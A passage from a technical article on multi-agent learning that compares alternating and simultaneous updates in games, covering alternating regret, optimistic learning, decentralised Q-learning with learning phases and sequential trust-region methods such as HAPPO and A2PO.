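Under alternating updates, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Substituting the formula for y′ turns x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ into x′(x′ + ηy) + y². Since x′ + ηy is the old x, this equals x′x + y², which is x² + y² − ηxy. As long as η is below 2, the agents therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium, neither converging to it nor diverging. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03.

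*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers the general version, in which each agent controls many numbers and a matrix determines how they interact. Simultaneous steps diverge for every positive step size, while alternating steps stay bounded if the step size is small enough relative to the strength of the interaction.

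### Why the average can settle when the strategies do not

The last iterate is the set of strategies in use at the end of learning, and the average iterate is the mean of all the strategies used along the way. The alternating agents' last iterate circles for ever, but their average iterate converges to the equilibrium. Each round, the y agent adds ηx′ to y, so after T rounds the x values it responded to add up to (y_T − y₀)/η. This sum stays bounded because y stays on the ellipse, so the average of x shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the example with η = 0.1, the average is at most about 0.02 after 1,000 rounds.

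The same sum gives a worse result for simultaneous agents, because y_T keeps growing. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, their average x after 1,000 rounds is about −1.1, no closer to the equilibrium than the starting point. Matching the step size to the length of the run fixes this. With η = 1/√T, the agents' distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of at most 1.65 over the whole run, and their average is within a constant multiple of 1/√T of the equilibrium.

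The gap between 1/T and 1/√T extends beyond this example. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1/T rate for alternating gradient steps in finite zero-sum games, and 1/√T as the classical guarantee for simultaneous steps.

A programmer who wants to compute a good strategy can use the average strategy, since the program can store it and play it later. Agents that interact while they learn play their current strategies, so for them the last iterate matters more. An agent that circles the equilibrium is predictable, and an outsider who knows where it is on the circle can beat it.

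In zero-sum games, the agents' average strategies are closely tied to regret, which measures how much worse an agent did than the best single strategy it could have kept throughout. When the two agents' regrets are added, their actual payoffs cancel because one agent's gain is the other's loss. The summed regret divided by the number of rounds, T, is therefore the total amount the two agents could gain if each best-responded to the other's average strategy. This total is called the duality gap, and it is zero only at an equilibrium, so the average strategies approach equilibrium whenever the regrets grow more slowly than T. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) credits this link to Freund and Schapire (1999).

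### Curved objectives

In the game xy, neither agent is penalised for its own distance from zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also consider ½x² + 10xy − ½y², where the x agent still minimises the value and the y agent maximises it. The squared terms penalise each agent for moving away from zero, and this curvature pulls both towards the equilibrium.

When the agents update simultaneously, they converge only if the pull toward the equilibrium overcomes the outward drift. Each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − η)² + 100η², which is below 1 only if η is below about 0.02. Even at the best step size, about 0.01, the agents need about 139 steps to halve their distance.

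When the agents alternate updates, their interaction produces no outward drift. Their spiral toward zero shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per round, the same rate at which each agent would approach zero on its own. This holds for step sizes η up to about 0.18. At η = 0.05, the agents halve their distance from zero in about 14 rounds.

How much the agents gain from alternating depends on the condition number κ, which in this example is the strength of the interaction divided by the curvature, or 10. If the interaction becomes stronger and simultaneous agents use their best step size, while alternating agents use the step size from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the number of rounds needed to halve the distance is:

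| κ | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139 | 14 |
| 100 | about 13,900 | 138 |
| 1,000 | about 1.4 million | about 1,390 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the objective is smooth and curved in both agents' variables, the number of rounds needed grows as κ² for simultaneous updates and as κ for alternating updates. So if the agents' influence on each other becomes ten times stronger relative to the curvature, simultaneous agents need a hundred times as many rounds and alternating agents ten times as many. An alternating round contains two turns, so if waiting is the bottleneck, the advantage is halved, to about fivefold at κ = 10.

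This proof covers only agents that are already near the equilibrium, except in a special class of games. Jaewook Lee, Hanseul Cho and Chulhee Yun extended the comparison to any starting point in 2024. Their bound for alternating steps grows as κ^1.5, which is worse than κ but better than the κ² for simultaneous steps.

### Scoring agents who take turns

An agent that must choose before seeing the outcome cannot guarantee regret below the order of √T over T rounds against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two options earns 1 and which loses 1. Any rule for choosing breaks even on average, but the option that happens to do better over all T rounds earns about 0.8√T on average. The agent's average regret is therefore about 80 after 10,000 rounds and 800 after a million.

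An agent that takes turns with its opponent is in a better position, because the opponent stands still while the agent responds. Each strategy of the opponent therefore meets two strategies of the agent, the one it was using before it saw the opponent's change and the one it chose afterwards. Alternating regret counts both. If fₜ is the loss function in round t and xₜ the agent's strategy, it equals

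Σ [fₜ(xₜ) + fₜ(xₜ₊₁)] − 2 minₓ Σ fₜ(x).

Nguyen and colleagues explain why ordinary regret does not suit agents who alternate. It counts one agent's payoff from a meeting after the other has updated its strategy, but the other's payoff from a meeting before that update, so the payoffs no longer cancel when the regrets are added. Counting both meetings for both agents makes the payoffs cancel again, up to a small remainder.

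The coin is harmless under this measure, since after each toss the agent can move to the winning option and earn 1. But an agent that always copies the last winner is still easy to exploit. Suppose option A earns 1 in odd rounds and loses 0.1 in even rounds, while option B loses 1 in odd rounds and earns 0.1 in even rounds. The copying agent holds the losing option before each switch and the winning one after it, so its two scores in each round cancel and it breaks even. Always playing A would earn 0.9 every two rounds, or 1.8 when each round counts twice, so the copying agent's alternating regret grows in proportion to time.

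*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, August 2026) gives a rule that avoids both problems. With d options and losses between −1 and 1, its alternating regret never exceeds 8 log d (about 18 for ten options and 55 for a thousand), whatever the opponent does and however long play lasts. The rule is a variant of Hedge, a standard method that gives each option a weight that falls exponentially with its accumulated loss. The variant then shifts some weight towards options that did better than average in the last round, and slightly discounts options whose last loss was far from the average. Without these changes, Hedge's alternating regret can grow as T^(1/3) over T rounds.

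Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, reached the same rate independently. The paper's lower bound shows where the log d comes from. In each round, an opponent keeps a random half of the remaining options good and makes the rest bad. The agent cannot tell beforehand which half will survive, so on average at least half its weight is on bad options. After the round, it can move all its weight to the good ones. With 1,024 options, only one is left after ten rounds, and the construction ends.

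The √T disappears because the agent already knows half of what its next choice will be scored on. Under ordinary regret, Hedge loses a little in every round because its weights are one round out of date, and these losses add up. Adjusting the weights more slowly reduces them but adds regret of its own, and the best balance between the two gives √T. Zhang's rule uses the known half of the score to cancel the loss from outdated weights, so that loss does not accumulate.

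For two agents in a zero-sum game, this gives average strategies whose duality gap shrinks as log d/T. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed gap is about 0.002, compared with about 0.04 for two agents that run ordinary Hedge simultaneously. The result covers only two agents, and Zhang leaves larger groups to future work. If agents choose from a continuous range with curved losses, alternating regret must grow with time, although only logarithmically. The second half of the score is meaningful only if the opponent keeps its strategy fixed while the agent responds, which requires a turn order.

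### One game, one algorithm, two schedules

Alternation can also determine whether the current strategies, and not just their averages, reach equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues show this for an algorithm in the regret matching family, which dates back to a 2000 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell. For each action, a regret-matching agent keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by playing that action, and it plays actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A later version, regret matching⁺, resets negative totals to zero so that the agent can quickly return to an action that starts to do well. Predictive versions add the latest round's regrets a second time, as a forecast of the next round. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm adds them at half weight.

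Their game is rock-paper-scissors with a bad fourth action. The row agent's payoffs are below, and the column agent's are the opposite:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both agents play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Both start by playing these three actions and a fourth equally often. Rock does slightly better than paper and scissors against this mixture because it beats the fourth action by a larger margin. The fourth action is in the game only to create this imbalance, and simultaneous agents never play it after the first update.

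If they update simultaneously, both agents move to 40 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 30 per cent scissors. Each then sees too much rock and shifts towards paper, so both are next at 40, 36 and 24 per cent. Their strategies stay identical and keep cycling through the three actions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the duality gap stays at about 0.58 or more in the long run, so each agent could always gain at least 0.29 per round by best-responding.

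If the agents alternate, the column agent moves to 40, 30 and 30 per cent while the row agent is still at the starting mixture. The row agent then responds to the extra rock by moving to about 33, 37 and 29 per cent. Their strategies are no longer mirror images, and they converge to the equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues prove that under alternation this algorithm converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and that the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks as 1/T.

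Since the game, the algorithm and the starting point are the same under both schedules, only the schedule can explain the difference. But the game's symmetry keeps the simultaneous agents in lockstep. Their averages still approach equilibrium, because the algorithm's ordinary regret grows no faster than √T. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Sullins and Kash that a close variant of the algorithm, in which the overall size of the regret totals never shrinks, converges to the set of equilibria under both schedules.

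### Why poker programs alternate

The best-known programs for two-player poker learn by playing against themselves with regret matching, updating the two players in turn. They use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate regret-matching learner at each decision point in the game. CFR⁺, a version of this method, has used alternating updates from the beginning. Cepheus, which nearly solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, used CFR⁺, as did Libratus, which beat top professionals at the no-limit form.

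Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers often test programs with alternating updates but prove theorems about simultaneous ones, and the proofs do not carry over automatically. Obscuro was the first program to reach superhuman strength at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, but nobody has a general proof that the alternating predictive algorithm it uses converges.

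Nguyen and colleagues also tested their half-forecast algorithm on 15 games, including small poker games, Liar's Dice, Battleship and parts of no-limit hold'em. They compared it with five other solvers by how quickly each reached three levels of accuracy. It was among the three fastest by running time in 30 of the 33 comparisons with enough results to rank. It needed fewer iterations than the full-forecast version in 20 comparisons, tied in 7 and needed more in 6, taking up to nearly three times as many on Battleship.

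In these experiments, the last iterate was far more accurate than the plain average on most of the games. The experiments do not show that alternating beats simultaneous updating in practice, because all six solvers alternate.

Alternating costs a poker program nothing, because the same program plays both sides.

### Forecasting instead of waiting

Agents that update simultaneously can get much of the benefit of alternating updates by forecasting what the others will do. In optimistic learning, an agent uses its latest observation as a forecast of the next one. It counts that observation twice, once as a record and once as a forecast, and removes the forecast when the next observation arrives.

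In the game xy, this amounts to responding to where the other agent will be if it keeps moving as it just did. If x₋ and y₋ are the values one step earlier, the updates are

x′ = x − η(2y − y₋) and y′ = y + η(2x − x₋).

Each plain simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With optimism, this factor soon becomes about 1 − η². At η = 0.1, optimistic agents are about 160 times closer to the equilibrium after 1,000 steps than when they started, whereas alternating agents without a forecast would still be circling it.

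Optimism and alternation can partly substitute for each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Alternating updates made training much faster and performed about as well as optimistic updates. Adding optimism helped only when the networks updated simultaneously.

Alternation also needs small steps in a way that optimism does not. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, study fictitious play, in which each agent best-responds to the average of everything the other has done. Such an agent jumps from one action to another instead of adjusting gradually. For zero-sum games with two actions each, they set out how fast the agents' regret grows over T rounds:

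| | At once | At once, with optimism | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual learners | at most √T | constant | at most T^(1/5) |
| Fictitious play | at most √T | constant | at least √T |

The results in the bottom row for optimism and alternation are their own. They prove the constant for games with a single equilibrium in which both agents mix their actions, and the lower bound for alternating agents in Matching Pennies. The lower bound is on alternating regret and holds for nearly all starting points.

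The proof for optimistic fictitious play tracks the agents' combined regret, called the energy. Under ordinary fictitious play, the energy never falls, and it rises by a fixed amount in roughly √T of the first T rounds. Optimistic agents respond to the forecast instead, and the energy cannot rise when the forecast leads them to the same actions as the true totals would. In runs of 10,000 rounds, including two games with 15 actions each, the regret of optimistic fictitious play stayed flat, while that of the other two versions grew roughly as √T.

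### Constant regret for agents that update at once

Optimism works because learning agents usually change their strategies gradually. Each agent's payoffs therefore change only a little between rounds, and the last round is a good forecast of the next one. Syrgkanis and colleagues used this idea in a 2015 proof that bounds each agent's regret by a constant, plus a term that grows when the agent's payoffs change, minus a term that grows when its own strategy changes. Payoffs change only because the other agents' strategies change, so when the bounds for all agents are added together, the negative terms can offset the positive ones.

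That is enough for two-player zero-sum games, where only the sum of the regrets matters. In other games each agent's own regret matters, and the sum can be small even when one agent's regret is large, because another's may be far below zero. Syrgkanis and colleagues could only prove a bound of order T^(1/4) on individual regret, which later papers reduced to powers of log T.

In August 2026, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, removed the growth in regret with a rule for simultaneous updates. It keeps every agent's regret below a fixed limit, however long they play, in any finite game with any number of agents. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently found a similar rule in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*. Both rules use forecasts based on more than the last round, and these forecasts become more elaborate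 as the number of agents increases.

The bound in Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's theorem includes the factor (n + 1)²¹, where n is the number of agents. For ten agents that factor alone is about 7 × 10²¹, so the theorem shows that a bound exists, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Soleymani and Piliouras reduced it to 96√n(2 + log d) for n agents with up to d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, using a forecast based only on the last round. Their rule multiplies the weight of each action by a factor based on how well that action did in the last round.

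With two agents and ten actions, the limit is about 584. The standard guarantee for Hedge, which grows as √T, is lower than this for roughly the first 300,000 rounds. The agents may do much better than either guarantee, but the theorem alone gives a reason to prefer the new rule only in long interactions.

Ha (2026) showed in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that plain Optimistic Hedge, a well-known method, also keeps every agent's regret below a fixed limit if all the agents use the same sufficiently small step size, so they do not need a new rule. The proof does not give the size of the limit or how small the step must be.

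When every agent has low regret, the mixture of everything they have played is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, and the agents' current strategies may keep changing. Tao and Zheng's result, published a few days before Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's, gave the first 1/T rate of convergence to such a distribution in two-player games with partly shared interests, but it required agents to update in turn. The simultaneous rules need no turn order and work for more than two agents.

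The constant limits on regret hold only if every agent follows the rule and the game does not change. Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard for an agent whose opponents do not follow the rule. The safeguard lowers the agent's learning rate when the payoffs it observes do not fit the expected pattern, and it keeps regret to the order of √T. The agents also need common rounds, and after every round each must learn what each of its actions, taken or not, would have earned against the others' current probabilities.

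## Agents that learn from rewards while the others are changing

The agents with constant regret learn after every round what each of their actions would have earned. Most learning programs find out only what their chosen action earned. They have to try the other actions to estimate their value, and those estimates may be out of date if their partners' behaviour has since changed. Even when all the estimates are right, changes that would each increase the reward on their own can reduce it when combined.

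### Learning from rewards alone

Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s of the environment and every action a. The entry estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step of delay makes a reward count for less, by a factor γ. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the entry to

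Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that gap the agent closes. With α = 0.1, new evidence of 7 moves an old estimate of 5 to 5.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries another at random, because otherwise it would never correct an entry that is too low.

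The policy-gradient methods from the earlier simulations adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead.

Amato notes that many agents can use any single-agent method if each runs it separately. These independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. This is correct as long as the others keep their policies fixed, since each agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which Q-learning solves under mild conditions. If the others are also learning, the environment is non-stationary, so the value of the same action in the same state can change over time.

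Suppose one of the two file-sharing programs tries both formats equally often and averages the results. The other uses format A for 10,000 exchanges and then switches to B. The first program will rate A above B for another 10,000 exchanges, although A no longer works. By then the other program may have switched again, if it is also learning. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Leslie and Collins that the Q-values of independent learners can fail to converge even in small games with a single state.

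### Agreed learning phases

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) solves this problem with agreed learning phases, during which no agent changes its policy. The agents run ordinary Q-learning in each phase and don't need to know that others exist. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced such phases for games without states.

The agents still revise simultaneously, so they also need inertia, and the game must be weakly acyclic, as in the earlier results on random delay. The proof uses the probability p that agents outside an equilibrium reach one in a given phase, and the probability q that agents at an equilibrium leave it. In the long run, the agents spend a share p/(p + q) of their time at an equilibrium, which is about 99 per cent when p = 0.1 and q = 0.001. Inertia keeps p above some minimum, and longer phases reduce q by making the estimates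 more accurate.

The equilibrium the agents reach may be a poor one, even if they are a team. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), by Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, addresses this with agents that remember how well past policies did and search at random among their policies. This version also relies on agreed phases.

### Phases that each agent chooses for itself

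The unsynchronised version by Yongacoglu and colleagues drops the agreement on when phases end. Each agent does the following:

1. It picks a length for its next phase, between T and R × T steps.
2. During the phase it follows its current policy, except that with a small probability ρ it takes a random action.
3. After every step it updates its Q-table with a constant learning rate α.
4. At the end of the phase it keeps its policy if the table rates every action in that policy within a tolerance δ of the best.
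5. Otherwise it still keeps its policy with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ it switches to a policy drawn at random from those that pass the test in step 4.

Earlier methods of this kind lowered the learning rate over time, which makes estimates settle when the environment doesn't change. But at a low rate, new evidence hardly changes the estimate, so after the other agents change their policies, an agent may take very long to unlearn what it knew about the old ones. With a constant rate α, the weight of old data shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each time the agent tries the action again. At α = 0.08, evidence from before a change loses more than half its weight after nine tries and about 98 per cent after fifty.

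The drawback is that the estimates never stop fluctuating. Step 4 therefore includes a tolerance, without which random errors would keep pushing agents away from equilibria. A lower α reduces the fluctuations but makes the memory longer, so the phases have to be longer too.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, agents who follow these steps are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. The result holds if the game is weakly acyclic and every state can be reached from every other. The learning rates must also be small enough, and T must be long enough for those rates and for R, the limit on how unequal phases may be.

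Their proof shows that even when agents ignore each other's timing, there are periods when none of them changes. Among any N + 1 successive update times of N agents, at least two belong to the same agent, so the N + 1 times span at least T steps, and one of the N gaps between them lasts at least T/N steps. All the agents' estimates can catch up during that gap. Inertia then gives some chance that only the right agent changes.

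The guarantee therefore requires long phases for large groups. If the estimates need 10,000 undisturbed steps to catch up, the proof requires phases of at least 100,000 steps for ten agents, which is also how long ten agents would take to revise once each in turn. The tolerance and the exploration rate also have hidden requirements. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference between the values of any agent's two actions, across everything the other agents might do. No agent can work out this difference from its own rewards.

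### What the simulations found

The simulated game has two agents, two states and two actions. In the low-cost state, the agents do best to choose the same action. In the high-cost state, they do best to choose different actions, because although matching is slightly better immediately, differing usually returns them to the low-cost state. If the agents' policies work badly together, either agent can fix the problem by changing its own policy, but if both change at the same time, the problem remains.

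Yongacoglu and colleagues ran 500 trials with phase lengths drawn at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, ρ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.08:

| Steps played | Trials at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

The starting figure matches chance, because four of the 16 joint policies are equilibria. After 40,000 steps, each agent had revised its policy only about four times.

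Agents with a common clock would probably have done worse. If both revised simultaneously every 10,000 steps, with perfect estimates and the same inertia, they would reach an equilibrium only when exactly one of them switched, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 per revision. After four revisions, about 84 per cent of trials would be at an equilibrium. Unequal phases make it less likely that both agents switch based on the same outdated information.

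The agents also did far better than the proof guarantees. For this game, the proof gives a lower bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² on the probability of moving from a bad joint policy to an equilibrium within two rounds of revision. The theorem shows that suitable settings exist but is little help in choosing them. The simulation covers only two agents, and the quiet periods shrink as agents are added.

### Moving towards a new policy gradually

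In all these methods, an agent that revises jumps straight to its new best response. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, November 2026), agents move gradually instead. Each agent acts on one set of values and learns another during a phase. At the end of the phase, it moves the first set a fraction of the way towards the second.

The agents learn with Expected SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), which values an action assuming that the agent will keep trying random actions afterwards, as these agents do. Q-learning values an action as if the random tries will stop, so decentralised Q-learning needs a low exploration rate. If the phases are long enough, the new method reaches an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games at any fixed exploration rate between 0 and 1. This equilibrium is between policies that include the random tries.

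Gradual updating can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. In the matching game, matching on A gives a reward of 2 and matching on B gives 1. Suppose that the row agent plays A, the column agent plays B, and each values its current action 1 higher than the other action. The new evidence favours B by 1 for the row agent and A by 2 for the column agent. If both agents move their values 10 per cent of the way towards the new evidence after each phase, the column agent switches to A after four phases. The row agent would need seven phases to switch to B, but once both play A it has no reason to switch. If they moved 60 per cent of the way, both would switch after the first phase and still not match.

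So small steps let the agent with more at stake go first, without any scheduler. This doesn't always lead to a better outcome. Martucci and colleagues study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains in the short run by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. With a memory of one round, the players can settle on mutual defection or on a "grim trigger" equilibrium, in which they cooperate until one of them defects. Smaller steps made cooperation more likely for some payoffs and defection more likely for others, depending on the differences between the values of the actions.

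Agents can also learn at different speeds, so that the fast learners face others whose policies barely change. Yongacoglu and colleagues mention one such method for two-player zero-sum games, with a guarantee for one of the players, and another in which agents alternate between slow and fast learning on a common schedule, but someone has to decide which agents learn slowly and when.

### When separate improvements add up to a loss

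Accurate estimates are not enough if agents then all act on them. Suppose that two agents share a single reward, which depends on whether each plays 0 or 1:

| | Agent 2: 0 | Agent 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: 0** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 1: 1** | 2 | −2 |

Both agents start at 0. Each correctly finds that it would gain 1 by switching alone, but if both switch, the reward falls by 3, from 1 to −2.

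Small steps increase the expected reward, but large ones reduce it. If each agent raises its probability of playing 1 from 0 to x, the expected reward changes by 2x − 5x², which is positive only if x is below 0.4. The reward peaks at 1.2, when x = 0.2. Two identical policy-gradient learners that take small steps and get the same information stop there, because neither gains by changing its own probability. However, any difference between them grows until one plays 1 and the other plays 0, for a reward of 2. Random variation in their experience usually creates such a difference.

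Trust-region methods, a family of policy-gradient methods, also work by limiting step size. They let a policy change only as far as data from the old policy can still be used to predict the result of the change. For a single agent, the exact version guarantees that no update lowers the expected reward. The best-known practical versions are TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and the simpler PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

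Wen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization*, explain why independent learners lose this guarantee. Each agent measures its improvement against the others' current policies, without knowing how the new policies will perform together. The guarantee must allow for an error that grows with the square of the total policy change, so the allowance is about four times as large when two agents make equal changes as when only one of them changes.

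Wen and colleagues keep the simultaneous updates but add a joint check. Each agent proposes a new policy, and the method then sets up a game in which each agent can either keep its old policy or switch to the new one. In the example, this game has three equilibria: only agent 1 switches, only agent 2 switches, or each switches with probability 0.2. The method picks one equilibrium, at random if there are several, and has each agent respond to the policies in it. In tests on grid worlds, simulated robots and Atari games, the method did better than independent PPO. Agents don't have to take turns, but the method requires access to every agent's policy during training.

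### Telling each agent what the others have just changed

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prevent the joint loss by updating the agents in turn. Their method relies on the advantage decomposition lemma. The advantage of a joint action is how much better it does than the team's current average. By the lemma, this advantage equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second's given the first agent's action, plus the third's given the first two agents' actions, and so on. The lemma holds in every game with a shared reward and for any ordering of the agents, because the intermediate terms cancel.

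In the example, the team's current reward is 1. Agent 1's switch has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. Once agent 1 plays 1, agent 2's switch has an advantage of −2 − 2 = −4. The two advantages sum to −3, which is the actual change in reward when both agents switch. Simultaneous learners would each calculate an advantage of 1 and predict a total gain of 2. If agent 2 updates second and uses the advantage of −4, it keeps playing 0 and the team earns 2.

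In each iteration, the method updates the agents one at a time in a random order. Each agent scores possible policies by their advantage, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy, and picks the one with the highest score. Keeping the old policy scores zero, so no agent's chosen policy scores below zero, and the team's expected reward never falls. Kuba and colleagues also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria if every order has a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn. As with other turn-taking methods, the equilibrium may not be the best one.

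Sequential updates of this kind avoid most of the waiting that makes turn-taking slow. The agents all use the same batch of interactions, reweighting it to allow for the updates made so far, so they don't each have to collect new data. Suppose both agents in the example played 1 with probability 0.1 while collecting data, and agent 1 then raises its probability to 0.5. Agent 2 gives a weight of 5 to every interaction in which agent 1 played 1, and a weight of 5/9 to every other interaction. Agent 2 would expect to gain 0.5 by playing 1 instead of 0 if it used the original data, but with the reweighted data it correctly expects to lose 1.5.

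### Results on benchmarks

The exact method is impractical for large problems, so Kuba and colleagues tested two approximations, HATRPO and HAPPO, which adapt TRPO and PPO. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot, both beat the leading methods of 2021 on every task tested. Those methods included MAPPO, a version of PPO in which all the agents update at once. HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. On three maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, all the methods won every time, so those results can't be used to compare sequential and simultaneous updating.

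Later tests on StarCraft were less favourable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, compared the methods on nine maps:

| Method | Update schedule | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | In turn | 81.9% |
| MAPPO | At once | 88.7% |
| CoPPO | At once, allowing for the others' changes | 90.5% |
| A2PO | In turn | 96.9% |

HAPPO's average is low because it won only 37.5 and 51.6 per cent of games on two maps where MAPPO won 82.8 and 90.6. On the other seven, HAPPO averaged about 93 per cent and MAPPO about 89. Updating in turn was therefore often better, but not reliably.

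Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to HAPPO's guarantee, which covers the team's whole round of updates but not each agent's step. One agent's update may therefore undo some of what earlier agents achieved. Their method, A2PO, corrects the estimated advantages for how earlier updates change the situations that agents will meet later. It also limits early agents' changes more strictly, because those changes affect every agent that updates afterwards. Half of the turns go to the remaining agent with the most to gain or lose, and half to agents drawn at random. In simulated five-a-side football, A2PO averaged 9.0 goals and MAPPO 2.0.

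*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, June 2026) identifies another weakness, in the reweighting. The weights of successive agents multiply, so a few interactions can dominate the estimates for agents late in the order. In an example from the paper, the m-th agent's average weight under the updated policies is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2, which is over 300 for the seventeenth agent. When Le and Ta trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the advantage estimates peaked at over a million.

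Le and Ta cap the combined weight of the earlier agents' changes at 1. In their experiments, the variance then stays around 1 regardless of the number of agents. The method still approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K over K iterations. They added the cap to HAPPO and compared it with the original HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO. Capped HAPPO did best overall on nine robot tasks and on two of three StarCraft maps. On the third map, with 27 agents, the original HAPPO was unstable and MAPPO did slightly better than capped HAPPO.

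The cap also introduces an error. In the two-agent example, it reduces the weight of 5 to 1, so agent 2 expects to gain 0.1 by playing 1 when it would lose 1.5. Capping discards some of the information about agent 1's update, which moves the method partway back towards simultaneous updating. The penalty on large changes reduces this problem, because smaller changes leave less information for the cap to discard.

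The evidence on whether the order of updates matters is mixed. Kuba and colleagues found that a fixed order did worse than a random one, especially with six agents, and Wang and colleagues got better results by choosing the order carefully. Le and Ta saw few differences between fixed and random orders in their tests.

### Is this still decentralised?

One objection to HAPPO and its successors is that they are effectively centralised. In HAPPO's training procedure, besides drawing the order of updates, a single program collects all the agents' experience, trains one network to predict the team's reward from the global state, and passes the running weights from each agent to the next.

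The objection applies to the training but not to the trained agents, each of which acts on its own observations without needing the others' actions or parameters. Amato calls this arrangement centralised training for decentralised execution and describes it as the most common kind. Someone who trains a team of robots in a simulator already has all the experience in one place, so updating the agents in turn adds only computing time.

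Agents that learn after deployment, on separate machines and for separate owners, could replace the program that draws the order with a shared random seed and send one another the weights, one number for each interaction in the batch. But they would still need the shared network, the global state and the same reward, because without a common reward there is no joint advantage to divide. According to Amato, agents have to learn in a fully decentralised way if no central training phase is available.

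The benchmarks do not compare central with independent learning, because MAPPO, which updates all the agents at once, also uses a central network during training. The tests therefore show how much the update schedule matters when a central trainer is available.

### How independent learners do in practice

Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that independent PPO, in which each agent also estimates rewards from its own observations, won nearly every game on most StarCraft maps. But the agents in those experiments were strongly coordinated, because they shared one set of policy parameters and were in effect copies of a single learner trained on all their experience.

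Sharing parameters also has a drawback when agents need to behave differently. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which n agents are split in advance into two equal groups and earn 1 only if everyone in one group plays 0 and everyone in the other plays 1. Separate policies can succeed every time. A shared policy that cannot tell the agents apart succeeds with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.2 per cent for ten agents. In the two-agent example above, a shared policy can earn at most 1.2, compared with 2 for separate policies.

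Without shared parameters, both independent PPO and MAPPO did clearly worse than HATRPO in Kuba and colleagues' robot tasks. In Le and Ta's tests, all the agents also had separate parameters, but MAPPO was still slightly ahead on the map with 27 agents. Simultaneous updates with limited steps can evidently work well in large teams, at least when a central network helps to estimate the rewards.

Some theory also supports fully independent learners. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Leonardos and colleagues that independent policy-gradient methods converge at a polynomial rate in Markov potential games, which extend potential games to environments with changing states. In these games, agents do not need to take turns if their update steps are small enough.

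Independent learners with partly opposed interests may settle on outcomes that suit them but nobody else. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020, independent Q-learners that set prices for competing firms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. How often this would happen in real markets is disputed. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by den Boer and colleagues, who argue that the learners in those simulations take implausibly long to reach such prices.

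## Experiments with language-model agents that act at the same time

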